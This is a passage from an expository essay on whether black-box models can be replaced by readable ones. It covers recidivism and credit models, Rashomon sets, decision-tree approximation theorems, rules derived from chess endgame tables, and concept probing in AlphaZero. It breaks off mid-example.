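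The constant λ sets the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Checking every possible list could take impractically long, even for a fairly small data set. CORELS uses theorems to discard most of the lists without examining them, and it found the best one for Broward County in under a minute.

A short list also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If people mistype 1 percent of the entries on 130-entry forms, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one error.

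The COMPAS example is weaker evidence that opaque models can be converted than it might seem, since COMPAS is apparently opaque only because the company keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin writes that, judging by its documentation, it would be an interpretable model if the company published it. The example shows that a prediction from over 130 factors may be no better than one from two or three, but it doesn't involve any concepts that humans lack.

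Even with similar error rates, the two models may also flag different people, or flag the same people for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the COMPAS scores. Its model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend only on things like age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data. In that case, ProPublica's model could predict the scores fairly well but have the wrong mechanism, as the Clock formula did for a network that used the Pizza algorithm.

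A 2018 contest comes closer to a test of trained black boxes. The credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. The organisers didn't ask for an interpretable model because they didn't expect one to be possible. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each variable. The model won a prize, and Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on FICO's data.

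### Many models fit the same data

Why should accurate models so often have simple rivals? Rudin's explanation starts with the *Rashomon effect*, which the statistician Leo Breiman named after a Kurosawa film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Many different models often describe the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as:

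{ f in F : error(f) ≤ error(best model in F) + θ }

Error here means error on the training data, and θ is the maximum amount by which a model's error may exceed the best model's. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class that belongs to the Rashomon set.

Rudin argues that a large number of models often fit a finite data set about equally well. If these good models make diverse predictions, a simpler function can probably approximate some of them well, and that function would then be a good model too. She presents this as a suspicion, not a proof. An easy way to guess whether there are many good models is to run several standard methods on the data. If random forests, neural networks and other quite different methods all score about the same, it is probably worth looking for a simple model.

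Recidivism models can differ in the features they use. Rudin and Carlson print a small decision tree that, like the CORELS list, predicts arrests within two years from age and prior offences, but the tree also uses the person's juvenile record, while the list uses sex.

Semenova and colleagues measured the effect on 52 public data sets, using decision trees of increasing depth for 38 of them and polynomials of increasing degree for the other 14. As the models became more complex, error fell at first, while the Rashomon ratio grew or stayed about the same. After a certain point, the error hardly changed and the ratio shrank. This happened on all 52 data sets. They found that the turning point is often a good place to stop adding complexity.

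But a large set of models doesn't have to contain a simple one. One sceptic compared the argument to saying that because there are many players in the NBA, some of them must be short. Semenova and colleagues recognise this and prove that a simple and accurate model exists only under additional assumptions. Roughly, if the simpler class of models can approximate the larger one, some simple model will be about as accurate as the best complex one. This leaves open whether readable models can approximate trained networks, which is the hardest part of the question here.

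*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) offers a condition that is easier to check. It argues that practitioners can expect simple models to do well when the data are noisy, even if they don't know how noisy. It also reports that on 19 data sets, the Rashomon ratio fell as decision trees and linear models became more complex. One reason is that adding levels can make a good tree bad in more ways than it can make a bad tree good.

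Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, offer a way to think about when readability costs accuracy. They treat it as a restriction on which models the training procedure may choose, and split the error of the chosen model into two parts:

error = (error of the best model allowed) + (loss from failing to pick the best one)

The best readable model can't be more accurate than the best model overall. But restricting the choice to readable models leaves fewer that fit the training data by luck, which can reduce the error from picking a bad one. The restriction can therefore raise or lower accuracy.

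A standard bound, which Rudin and Carlson use in their tutorial, gives a sense of the sizes involved. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of every model in a finite class F on new data exceeds its error on n training examples by at most:

√( (ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Take δ = 0.05 and 10,000 training examples. For a class of a million models the bound is about 3 percentage points, and for a class of 2^1000 models it is about 19. With 100 million examples, both figures are below 0.2 percentage points. The smaller class then has almost no advantage left, and if its best model is worse, there is little to make up for that. (These are worst-case limits, and large networks often do much better than such bounds suggest.)

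Noise in the outcomes probably explains much of Rudin's success with simple models for recidivism and credit. Two people of the same age with the same record may behave differently, so even the best model will make many mistakes, and a few rules can capture most of what is predictable. A task like modular addition has no noise, and a model can be right every time. So when a model performs extremely well, noise is less likely to be a reason that a simple model can match it.

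### From case files to raw sound

Critics of Rudin reply that her examples are tasks with a few meaningful features. She partly agrees, writing in an appendix that machine-learning research focuses on images and speech because these come as pixels and sound files, where the choice of algorithm does affect performance. She still thinks readable models are possible for images, and points to networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical blue jay. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on, but a learned network still does the comparing, so only the last step becomes readable.

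*Beyond Sparsity* (2017) describes experiments on time-series data, including one on recognising stop phonemes (consonants such as p, t and k) in speech recordings. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. One critic read the paper as showing about 0.95 for the neural network and 0.75 for a decision tree, which would be a very large difference.

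The results in the paper's appendix are less extreme. The recurrent networks scored between 0.917 and 0.962, while a decision tree trained on its own scored 0.867. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, scored 0.775, the closest figure to 0.75. The critic may have had a smaller tree in mind, since a tree's score depends on its size.

The correction doesn't help the case for trees very much, because the tree was still less accurate than the networks on this task. It ranked about 13 percent of pairs in the wrong order, more than three times the best network's rate of about 4 percent. To get that score, it needed an average of 59 yes-or-no questions per prediction, which is too many for anyone to follow comfortably, while the CORELS list never needs more than three.

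*Beyond Sparsity* mainly aimed to make neural networks easier to imitate with decision trees. Its method adds a training penalty that grows with the size of the tree needed to imitate the network, so the network learns to behave in ways that a small tree can copy. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* discussed networks of this kind.

A longer paper on the method, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019), measures a tree's faithfulness by the share of examples on which the tree and the network agree. Repeated training runs produced stable trees when the penalty was strong, but the trees varied a lot in size and shape when it was weak. On the speech data, training with the penalty took less than twice as long as training with an ordinary one. The extra time seems reasonable if someone is about to train a model anyway. But this training produces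 a different network, chosen because a tree can imitate it, so we learn little about whether the unpenalised network had a readable equivalent.

### Short formulas that are hard to learn

Even on structured data, a short model can exist without being easy to find. Rudin gives an example of a rule for refusing loans. The bank refuses if:

(the credit history is too short AND there is a bad past trade) OR (there are at least four bad past trades) OR (there is a recent delinquency AND a high percentage of delinquent trades)

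This is a *3-term DNF*, meaning three groups of conditions joined by OR, with the conditions inside each group joined by AND. It is easy to read, and the bank can justify any refusal by pointing to a single group. According to Rudin, a single group is still enough even if the full rule has hundreds. A customer could understand the decision about their own loan without reading the rest.

Dziugaite and colleagues use formulas of this form to show that requiring a readable answer can make learning harder. Unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can always learn such a rule from examples and write its answer as a 3-term DNF. An efficient algorithm does exist if the answer may take a longer form. Converting a rule to that form creates one clause for every way of picking one condition from each of the three groups, with OR between the conditions in a clause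 and AND between the clauses. The loan rule becomes 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 clauses. If each group had ten conditions, there would be 1,000.

The two forms perform equally well because they give the same answer for every customer. The short one exists, but the efficient algorithm finds the long one. This is a worst-case result, and Rudin points out that people can still solve particular problems despite such results, as they did with CORELS. But we can't assume in general that anyone who can train an accurate model can also find its shortest readable form.

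Length is also only a rough guide to readability. Bersimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, suggest that people read a model step by step, for example one term or one split at a time. They give a toy example in which a formula estimates a child's age from normalised height and weight:

age = 2.12 · height − 0.94 · weight

A formula that predicts children's ages from their height and weight has a mean squared error of 0.25, compared with 2.04 with no terms. Starting with the height term reduces the error to 1.13, so the model already makes some sense at that step. Starting with the weight term raises it to 4.74, because heavier children are usually older but the formula subtracts the weight term. The final model is the same either way, but it is much easier to follow when height comes first. Bertsimas and colleagues also propose plotting the best accuracy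 available at each level of readability, which would show how much accuracy is lost as readability increases.

### Three possibilities for any concept

The results so far concern particular data sets or kinds of formula. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) proves a much more general result about when small decision trees can replace a classifier. The result covers only whether such trees exist, not how to find them.

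The classifier can be a neural network or anything else that outputs yes or no. Its *concept* is the set of inputs for which it outputs yes. The base vocabulary is a set of simple yes-or-no questions, and a decision tree arranges these questions so that each answer leads to another question or to a final label. The tree's depth is the largest number of questions on any path. Its error is the probability that its label differs from the classifier's on an input drawn from a given distribution.

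Bressan and colleagues assume that the vocabulary is simple in a technical sense called finite VC dimension. This means there is a limit on how many inputs its single questions can divide into yes and no in every possible combination. Then exactly one of the following is true:

- **Not approximable.** Under some distribution, there is an accuracy that no tree can reach.
- **Approximable without a depth bound.** Trees can reach any accuracy short of perfection under any distribution, but no limit on their depth that depends only on the accuracy holds for all distributions.
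- **Constant depth.** There is one depth that suffices for every such accuracy and every distribution.

By the theorem, if any depth limit that depends only on accuracy works for all distributions, a constant limit does too. This rules out intermediate cases, such as concepts that need a few more questions each time we halve the error.

The paper illustrates this with a ball and half-spaces. In two dimensions, the ball is a disk, and each question asks which side of a straight line a point is on.

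| Vocabulary | Concept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical lines only | Disk | Not approximable |
| All straight lines | Disk | Approximable without a depth bound |
| All straight lines | Disk with an empty gap around it | Constant depth |

No number of vertical lines can separate the centre of the disk from a point far above it. With straight lines in every direction, a polygon can approximate the disk as closely as we like. But the polygon needs many sides if nearly all the inputs lie very close to the disk's edge, and they can lie arbitrarily close to it. If no input ever falls inside a ring around the disk, the number of sides needed is limited, because any polygon whose edge stays within the ring classifies every input correctly.

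For a disk of radius 1, the polygon needs 8 sides if the gap is 0.1, 23 if it is 0.01 and 223 if it is 0.0001. A tree that checks one side at a time has at most that many questions on a path. These numbers are constants, as the theorem states, but they depend on the concept and, heavily, on the dimension. In 100 dimensions, a flat-sided shape that fits inside a gap of 0.1 around the ball has at least 10^37 sides. The constant from the paper's construction is therefore useless in practice, though a cleverer tree might need far fewer questions.

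The proof explains why there is nothing between "no bound" and "constant". Suppose that under every distribution, some tree of depth d agrees with the classifier at least 60 percent of the time. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is then a single mixture of such trees in which, for any given input, about 60 percent of the trees are right. We can draw a fixed number r of trees from the mixture and let them vote. If r is large enough, the majority will be right. Attaching the trees end to end turns the vote into one tree of depth r · d, and r doesn't depend on the accuracy we want. (The argument first covers finite sets of inputs and then extends to all distributions by sampling.)

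Suppose instead that no fixed depth achieves 60 percent accuracy under every distribution. For any proposed limit on depth, Bressan and colleagues mix a series of increasingly difficult distributions with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the mixture requires a tree deeper than the limit. Therefore a concept either has trees of constant depth or has no depth bound at all, and a guarantee of doing slightly better than chance is enough for constant depth.

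If the VC dimension is infinite, a tree whose depth grows at most with the logarithm of 1/error is enough. Bressan and colleagues don't know whether this growth is ever necessary. They also show that the same threefold division holds for a large class of measures other than tree depth, including circuit size.

Another example from the proof shows how much the vocabulary matters. The inputs are whole numbers from 0 upwards, and the concept is "greater than 0". The vocabulary contains the questions "is it 1?", "is it 2?" and so on, but not "is it 0?". If the input is 0 half of the time and otherwise equally likely to be any number from 1 to n, a tree needs at least n/5 questions on its longest path to be right 60 percent of the time. Since n can be arbitrarily large, no fixed depth is enough. If we add "is it 0?" to the vocabulary, one question is always enough.

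### What remains when inputs are finite

All of this is much less informative for models that run on computers. An image or sound file has a fixed number of bits, so there are finitely many possible inputs. If the vocabulary can distinguish any two of them, we can build a tree that splits the inputs until only one is left on each branch, then outputs the classifier's answer for that input. This tree is always right and has a fixed depth, so every concept on such a domain belongs to the constant-depth case.

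For a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels, no path through the tree needs more than 100 questions, but the tree can have 2^100 leaves, one for each row of the lookup table. So for practical models, the theorem neither rules out any conversion nor provides a usable one. Whether a conversion is usable depends on how large the constant is, and on whether we measure it by the length of one path or by the size of the whole tree.

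The parity function shows how large a decision tree can get. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. An XOR gate computes the parity of two bits, so a chain of 19 gates computes the parity of 20 bits. A decision tree that tests one bit at a time has to test all 20 on every path, because changing any one bit changes the answer. It therefore has 2^20 = 1,048,576 leaves.

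Allowing some errors doesn't make the tree much smaller. If a path ends after 19 questions or fewer, at least one bit remains unknown, and exactly half of the inputs that follow that path have odd parity. On uniformly distributed inputs, any tree of depth under 20 is therefore right exactly half of the time, the same as guessing. A tree that is right 90 percent of the time still needs at least 838,861 leaves.

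| Description of 20-bit parity | Size | Size for n bits |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit of XOR gates | 19 gates | n − 1 |
| Circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates | 76 gates | 4(n − 1) |
| Decision tree over single bits | 1,048,576 leaves | 2^n |
| Decision tree with the question "is the number of 1s odd?" | 2 leaves | 2 |

The circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates replaces each XOR gate with four simpler ones. It starts from the same single bits as the large tree but is thousands of times smaller, because it can store an intermediate result such as "odd so far" and use it again, which a tree can't do. So part of the difficulty comes from using trees rather than from the concepts available. Parity has no readable model of similar size if only trees over single bits count as readable, though anyone who can read circuits can already read the original.

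Parity also shows a limit of the Rashomon argument, because we can't infer that a simple model exists from the number of good models alone. More than 2^84,000 different classifiers agree with 20-bit parity on at least 99 percent of inputs, but none of them is a tree of depth under 20. Semenova and colleagues use the share of good models among all possible classifiers for this reason. That share is tiny for parity, so the example doesn't contradict them.

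With "parity of these bits" in the vocabulary, the tree needs only one question. The new concept has a short definition, which is whether the number of 1s is odd, so adding it is different from inventing a word for everything the model does. Even if the definition counts towards the readable model's size, the total is far below a million leaves. The original model hasn't changed, but once a person learns the concept, a readable model of similar size exists for them where none did before. Similarly, the weights of the networks that multiply looked patternless until researchers relabelled the numbers by their discrete logarithms.

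Whether a readable version of a model is similar in size therefore depends on the vocabulary available, and the answer can change when people learn new concepts. How much such learning can help depends on whether people can learn every concept that a model uses, and parity is too easy a concept to settle that. Size also depends on vocabulary in the COMPAS example, though this is easier to overlook. The CORELS list has only three rules because "age" and "prior offences" were already columns in the table. If the input were scanned court files, the rules would stay the same, but the readable model would also have to include a way to find and count the offences.

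## Chess endgame tables and the search for rules behind them

An endgame table is a file that lists every legal arrangement of a few chess pieces, with the result of each if both sides play perfectly. A program that follows the table never makes a mistake. But the table describes each position only by the squares that the pieces stand on, whereas the CORELS list could use columns such as "age" and "prior offences". Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to replace such tables with rules that people can learn.

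### Working backwards from checkmate

A program builds the table in reverse. It marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move, then goes through the unmarked positions again and again, applying two rules:

- A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
- A position is lost for the player to move if there are legal moves and all of them lead to positions that are won for the opponent.

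When a pass marks no new positions, the remaining positions are draws. Captures and promotions change which pieces are on the board, so the program needs the tables for the resulting endgames first.

Here are four steps from the table for king and queen against king. A half-move is a move by one player.

| Half-moves to mate | Player to move | White king | White queen | Black king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
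| 0 | Black | c6 | b7 | b8 |
| 1 | White | c6 | h7 | b8 |
| 2 | Black | c6 | h7 | c8 |
| 3 | White | c5 | h7 | c8 |

In the third row, Black can only move to b8 or d8, and White then mates on b7 or d7. The program has to check both replies before it marks the position as lost. In the last row, White reaches that position by moving the king to c6.

To play perfectly, a program only has to look up in the table every position it can reach in one move and choose the quickest win, or a draw if it cannot win, or the slowest loss if it cannot draw. Nothing in the table corresponds to a threat or a plan. *Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985) describes an early example by Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories. Thompson had no complete set of rules for playing king and queen against king and rook, and instead had a computer work out what to do in all four million positions.

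Tables have since become much larger. The sizes below are for Syzygy, a compact format that many chess programs use.

| Pieces, including kings | Legal positions | Size | Longest known win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 GB | mate in 262 moves |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB | mate in 549 moves |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | about 2,000 TB (estimate) | 584 moves to a capture, promotion or mate |

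The seven-piece set took five months to compute on two machines, one of which ran 384 threads, according to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*. Nobody has finished the eight-piece set, but *Op1* describes a partial version that Lichess put online in 2025. It covers positions in which a white and a black pawn block each other on the same file, so that neither can promote until something is captured. These are only 1.3 percent of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in real games. The tables for them take up 63 TiB (about 69 TB).

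Strong players have trouble learning from the longest wins. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some six-piece examples and found them eerie. He wrote that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than a beginner, and compared the experience to hearing the meaning of life in Estonian. Shorter wins can be hard too. Petrosian and Korchnoi, two of the best players of their time, drew a game in 1976 from a position that Lichess now lists as a win for White. Analysts took about thirty years to establish that Black had exactly one drawing move at a critical point in a 1984 world championship game between Karpov and Kasparov.

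The tables have also shown that some rules people believed were wrong. Two bishops generally beat a lone knight, though Horwitz and Kling proposed in 1851 that the knight could hold out with a particular defence.

### The human window

Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher in Edinburgh, used the term *human window* for the range of programs that are small enough for a person to remember and quick enough to work through in their head. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* analyses chess endgames as trade-offs between program size and running time.

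The endgame of king and pawn against king has 83,622 legal positions with Black to move, too many to memorise. One part of the problem is whether White's pawn can safely run to the last rank without help from a king move. A person could work this out with a simple search nine half-moves deep, but might have to examine 30,000 positions, which would take three and a half days at ten seconds each. A decision tree with eight questions gives the same answers as the search.

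The computer scientist Ross Quinlan wrote ID3, a program that builds such trees from a table. Someone first writes a set of tests, or attributes, such as whether Black can capture the pawn immediately. Each position then becomes a list of answers. ID3 builds a tree that correctly classifies a small sample of these lists, then checks the rest for exceptions, which are lists the tree gets wrong. It adds some of the exceptions to the sample and builds a new tree, repeating this until none are left. Since the table covers every position, the final tree classifies them all correctly.

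If a won position and a drawn one have the same answers on every test, ID3 reports a clash. This shows that the set of attributes is too small, but ID3 can't supply the missing concept, so a person has to refine the attributes.

Michie (1982) compared three solutions for patterns in the endgame of king and rook against king and knight: a conventional hand-written program, a look-up table of 428 combinations of attribute answers, and a tree from ID3. He wrote that chess masters recognise these patterns easily, but programmers found them effectively impossible to code. Quinlan's trees were correct, and Quinlan later reported rules that ran five times faster than the best human-written rules.

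People couldn't follow these rules, however. *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983) names opaque rules as a drawback of earlier work of this kind. Rules written by people could be opaque too. In 1977, Don Beal solved king and pawn against king with a table of only 48 rules, which were correct and fast but, in Shapiro's words, "completely opaque to human inspection".

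Michie thought such systems could be valuable but didn't count them as expert systems, which he said had to give reasons that a human expert could relate to. Shapiro describes a practical benefit of such reasons. In 1975, productivity at a Dutch steel mill fell after the company installed automatic controls. The operators didn't fully understand the control programs, so they stood back and intervened too late.

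### Rules from a divided problem

Shapiro's remedy was to have an expert divide the problem into a few subproblems before ID3 built any trees. The expert keeps dividing any that are still too hard until a programmer can write each remaining test in a short piece of code. ID3 then builds a small tree for each subproblem and finally one tree that combines them. Shapiro called this *structured induction*.

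Tim Niblett, who had already written a strategy for king and pawn against king, divided that endgame into five subproblems. One is whether the pawn can run, another covers pawns on the edge of the board, and the other three depend on how far the pawn has advanced. In the top-level tree, Black loses if the answer to any subproblem is yes. The rules classified all 83,622 positions correctly.

Niblett's division into subproblems had worked when it was White's turn to move, but with Black to move the team had to add one attribute. It covers positions where White has two ways to win and Black can prevent either but not both. Each subproblem considered separately then comes out as "no", although White wins. This is a small example of how someone can understand every part of a solution and still miss how the parts interact.

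In the second, harder experiment, White has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from promotion, and Black has a king and a rook. Shapiro couldn't find this case covered in any chess book, and the chess masters he consulted thought nobody could write complete rules for it. He and two students, Rob Gordon and Marcel Schoppers, divided the problem, though none of them was a strong player. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, then supplied positions meant to make their rules fail.

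They worked without a table, because none was available yet. When Shapiro later checked the rules against all 209,718 positions, the first version turned out to have been wrong in 1,918 of them. After three rounds of corrections with Kopec's examples, the number had fallen to 227, then 69, then 15. With the table to show the remaining errors, Shapiro fixed all 15 in under two hours. The top level of the finished rules is short:

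| Test, in order | If yes | Positions decided |
|---|---|---|
| Can White safely capture the rook? | White wins | 21,391 |
| Can Black exploit a delay before the pawn promotes? | White doesn't win | 43,663 |
| Does a black piece control the promotion square? | White doesn't win | 36,081 |
| Is White in stalemate? | White doesn't win | 48 |
| Is there a good delayed skewer? | White doesn't win | 101 |
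| None of these | White wins | 108,434 |

A skewer is an attack on the king that wins the piece behind it once the king moves. The second and fifth tests are subproblems with their own trees. Altogether there are nine trees on four levels. Shapiro allowed at most seven attributes per tree, and nearly all the trees are simple chains like this one.

| | King and pawn v king | King and a7-pawn v king and rook |
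|---|---|---|
| Legal positions | 83,622 | 209,718 |
| Different combinations of answers | 2,412 | 3,196 |
| Examples needed without a division | 304 | 175 |
| Examples needed with a division | 60 | 61 |
| Trees | 6 | 9 |
| Nodes in all trees | 83 | 108 |
| Final accuracy | 100% | 100% |

These results probably come closer than any others in chess to what the claim about readable models requires, because the readable rules perform as well as the table and are about as small as an unreadable alternative. When Shapiro gave ID3 all the attributes for the second endgame without dividing the problem, it produced equally accurate trees with 95.6 nodes on average. The readable rules have 13 percent more nodes, and the undivided trees took about 15 percent less computation per position. But Shapiro considered the undivided trees incomprehensible.

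Counting nodes leaves out the attributes. The second endgame has 36 of them, averaging about fifteen statements of code each, so its 108-node tree relies on roughly 540 statements. Most of the chess knowledge is in that code. For king and pawn against king, the team often adjusted an attribute to fix a single wrong position, and Shapiro admits that the results were cumbersome and opaque inside. He found the rules for the harder endgame more readable. There the team had to satisfy an expert, Kopec, rather than match a table, so each attribute had to correspond to something he recognised.

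People therefore did much of the converting themselves. Shapiro tried to measure how much by giving ID3 the 61 examples that had been enough for the divided problem, but without the division. The resulting trees were right 72 percent of the time on average, compared with 62 percent for always guessing that White wins. Using information theory, he estimated that the division accounted for 84 percent of the rules' power to classify positions. He noted that this figure would be too high if ID3 does worse with many attributes at once, as it may. But he also doubted that he could have found adequate attributes without first dividing the problem.

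The rules could also give the right answer for the wrong reason. ID3 left out the test for checkmate because other tests already gave the right result. In two of the examples, White has already been checkmated. The rules correctly classify these positions as not won for White, but the explanation they give is a delay in promoting the pawn. These explanations would mislead a student learning the game.

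Shapiro also suggested accepting a few errors in exchange for shorter rules. Dropping two special cases from the tree for whether the pawn can run reduces it from 17 nodes to 13. The shorter tree is still right in 99.998 percent of positions, with about two errors in 83,622.

### Do the rules help people play?

Shapiro called his rules "brain-compatible", meaning that a person could understand them and check them mentally. His evidence for this was mostly the judgement of people involved in the project. Kopec compared three styles of automatic explanation and preferred the shortest. Shapiro had known nothing about the second endgame and ended up discussing it with Kopec as an equal, but he had spent weeks writing the rules, and he didn't test whether anyone else could learn from them.

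Stephen Muggleton, who had written a compiler for a rule language based on Shapiro's findings, later took up this question. Michie had proposed a standard called *ultra-strong machine learning*, under which a program must teach people what it has learned well enough to improve their performance. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues tested people on logical relations. Participants couldn't work out a relation from examples, but they could apply a definition that a program had learned. This matters for alien concepts because it suggests that people can understand some concepts they would have great difficulty discovering themselves.

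A follow-up, *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), looked for cases where such help does harm. The researchers took rules that their program MIPlain had learned for simple games and turned them into written explanations. They compared participants' performance and analysed what participants said about their strategies. Some explanations helped, but others made people play worse than those who had learned without them.

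The study attributes the harm to two conditions. The space of possible rules was too large for people to learn the theory, and the theory had no shortcuts that made it easier to apply than working out a move directly. The paper calls the acceptable range a *cognitive window*, which closely resembles Michie's human window. So a rule can be correct and written in familiar terms and still leave a person worse off than having no rule. But the study used simple games, and we don't know whether Shapiro's nine trees would fall inside the window.

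### Endgames without a known rule

Progress beyond these two endgames was limited. Robert Reinke, a student who worked with Shapiro, wrote rules for the same pieces with the pawn on b7 instead of a7, and the rules were right in 94.8 percent of positions. Shapiro proposed king, rook and pawn against king and rook as a later target. The endgame scholar John Roycroft told him that even the best experts could not fully explain that endgame or reliably classify its positions. *Chess Endgames and Neural Networks* (Haworth and Velliste, 1998) still described a simple, usable theory of an endgame as a "holy grail" that might not exist.

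An arbitrary table of trillions of positions would usually contain too much information for a short rule to reproduce. Even Shapiro's 209,718 positions can be labelled as won or not won in 2^209,718 ways, far more than there are short rules. But chess tables aren't arbitrary. The rules of chess and the procedure for working backwards from mate fit on a few pages, and together they generate every endgame table exactly. All of these tables therefore have a short, readable and perfectly accurate description, although nobody could carry it out by hand.

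Nobody has found a rule for the larger endgames that is both short and quick. Failed attempts are only weak evidence that none exists, especially since so few people have tried. Shapiro's team needed about six weeks for the first endgame and ten for the second, and every attempt depended on the attributes somebody happened to think of. To show that no such rule exists, someone would have to rule out every vocabulary people could learn, including concepts nobody has invented yet. The size of the tables and Krabbé's bewilderment fall far short of showing that.

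### Evaluating the whole game

No table covers the full game with 32 pieces, so most programs search ahead and use an evaluation function to score the positions they reach. Until 2020, the leading free program, Stockfish, used a function that its developers had written by hand. It added up points for features that chess players have names for, such as material, king safety and passed pawns. In August 2020, the developers added a small neural network that scores positions directly from the placement of the pieces. In their tests, the program gained more than 80 points on the Elo rating scale, enough to score about 61 percent against the hand-written version. They later removed the old function.

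Both versions searched ahead in a similar way, so the 80-point difference is a fair measure of the performance gap between one readable evaluation and one network. But the hand-written function was the best that people had managed to write, and it wasn't derived from the network. A readable version of the network might do better, though we can't tell from the 80 points by how much.

Current versions of Stockfish hardly need endgame tables. In a test quoted in the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), Stockfish played 50,000 games against a copy of itself that could consult six-piece tables. The copy was stronger by only 1.26 Elo points, with a margin of error of 1.46. The test doesn't show that Stockfish plays every endgame perfectly, since most games are probably decided before the tables matter. But in practice, the engine's search and network can almost completely replace a 160 GB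 table, and a person still can't tell from either the table or the engine why a position is won.

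## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a chess program that DeepMind trained without any human games. It started with only the rules and improved by playing against itself until it could beat the best human players and the strongest earlier programs. An image classifier learns from labels that people wrote, so it isn't surprising when some of its features match human words. AlphaZero had no such human input, so a match between its concepts and human ones would be more surprising.

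AlphaZero combines a neural network with a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move and a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result. These outputs guide the search. During training, the network learns to predict which moves the search will rank highest and who will win. As these predictions improve, so does the search.

### Human concepts inside the network

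In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for familiar chess concepts in AlphaZero's neural network. They wrote each concept as a function that assigns a number to a position. For the "bishop pair", the number is 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square and 0 otherwise. They programmed 116 concepts themselves and took others from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8.

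For each concept, the researchers fitted a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the network's activity at one layer that predicts the concept's value as closely as possible. They did this for every layer and at many stages of training, fitting most probes on about 100,000 positions from human games and testing them on other positions. Many of the probes did poorly on the raw board and on an untrained network, so any later success was probably due to training.

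They also tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position from a few human concepts, to see which of them mattered and when. Training lasted a million steps, but much of the recognisable chess knowledge appeared early:

| Training steps | What McGrath and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space begin to predict the network's evaluation |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to do so |
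| About 32,000 | Probes start to read many concepts well |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network adopts the standard opening moves |
| After 128,000 | The values of the pieces come close to those in chess books |

Much of the network's computation remained unexplained. The probes' accuracy typically rose through the first ten of the network's twenty main blocks and then levelled off. The later blocks must therefore either choose moves or compute something that wasn't on the researchers' list. Stockfish's scores for threats and material became harder to read from the network's activity as AlphaZero grew stronger. When McGrath and colleagues split that activity into components automatically, they couldn't explain most of the components in the later layers.

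A successful probe also shows only that a layer contains some information. The network may not use it.

Separate training runs of AlphaZero didn't always produce the same preferences. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs gave one reply a probability of about 90 percent, and the other two gave a similar probability to a different reply. Many people consider the two replies equally good. So a readable model of AlphaZero from one run might not be faithful to AlphaZero from another, much as the Clock formula fits one network for modular addition and not another.

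Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in a different kind of chess network, with 270 million parameters. Their probes detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. That may be right, but a probe can also fail because the network has discarded information it no longer needs, or stores it in a form that the probe's weighted sum can't recover.

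An unfamiliar representation may also not be worth learning. Lomasov and colleagues report that this network drops from grandmaster strength toward amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. So some of what it computes in ordinary chess may be closer to memorised patterns than to concepts.

### A concept as a direction

A probe can find only concepts that somebody has already written down, so it can't find an alien one. The forum post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* mentions an argument by the researcher Collin Burns that methods without human labels should keep working on systems that surpass people. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried such a method on AlphaZero and then taught grandmasters the concepts it found.

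They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task, with the irrelevant parts removed. They represent it in the network as a direction in one layer's activity, which is a list v with one number for each neuron. A position's score on the concept is the weighted sum v · z, where z is the layer's activity for that position.

To find v, they use AlphaZero's own preferences. The search produces a line of play that AlphaZero chooses and others that it rejects. If the chosen line follows a plan, its positions should score higher on the concept behind that plan than those in a rejected line. Schut and colleagues therefore look for the v that solves:

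minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

Here z⁺(t) is the layer's activity after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻(t) is the same for the rejected line. Minimising the sum of absolute values pushes most of the numbers in v to zero, so the concept depends on few neurons. (If every number were zero, v would satisfy the conditions as written, so some further requirement has to exclude that answer.)

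An invented layer with three neurons shows how this works:

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.6, 0.5) |
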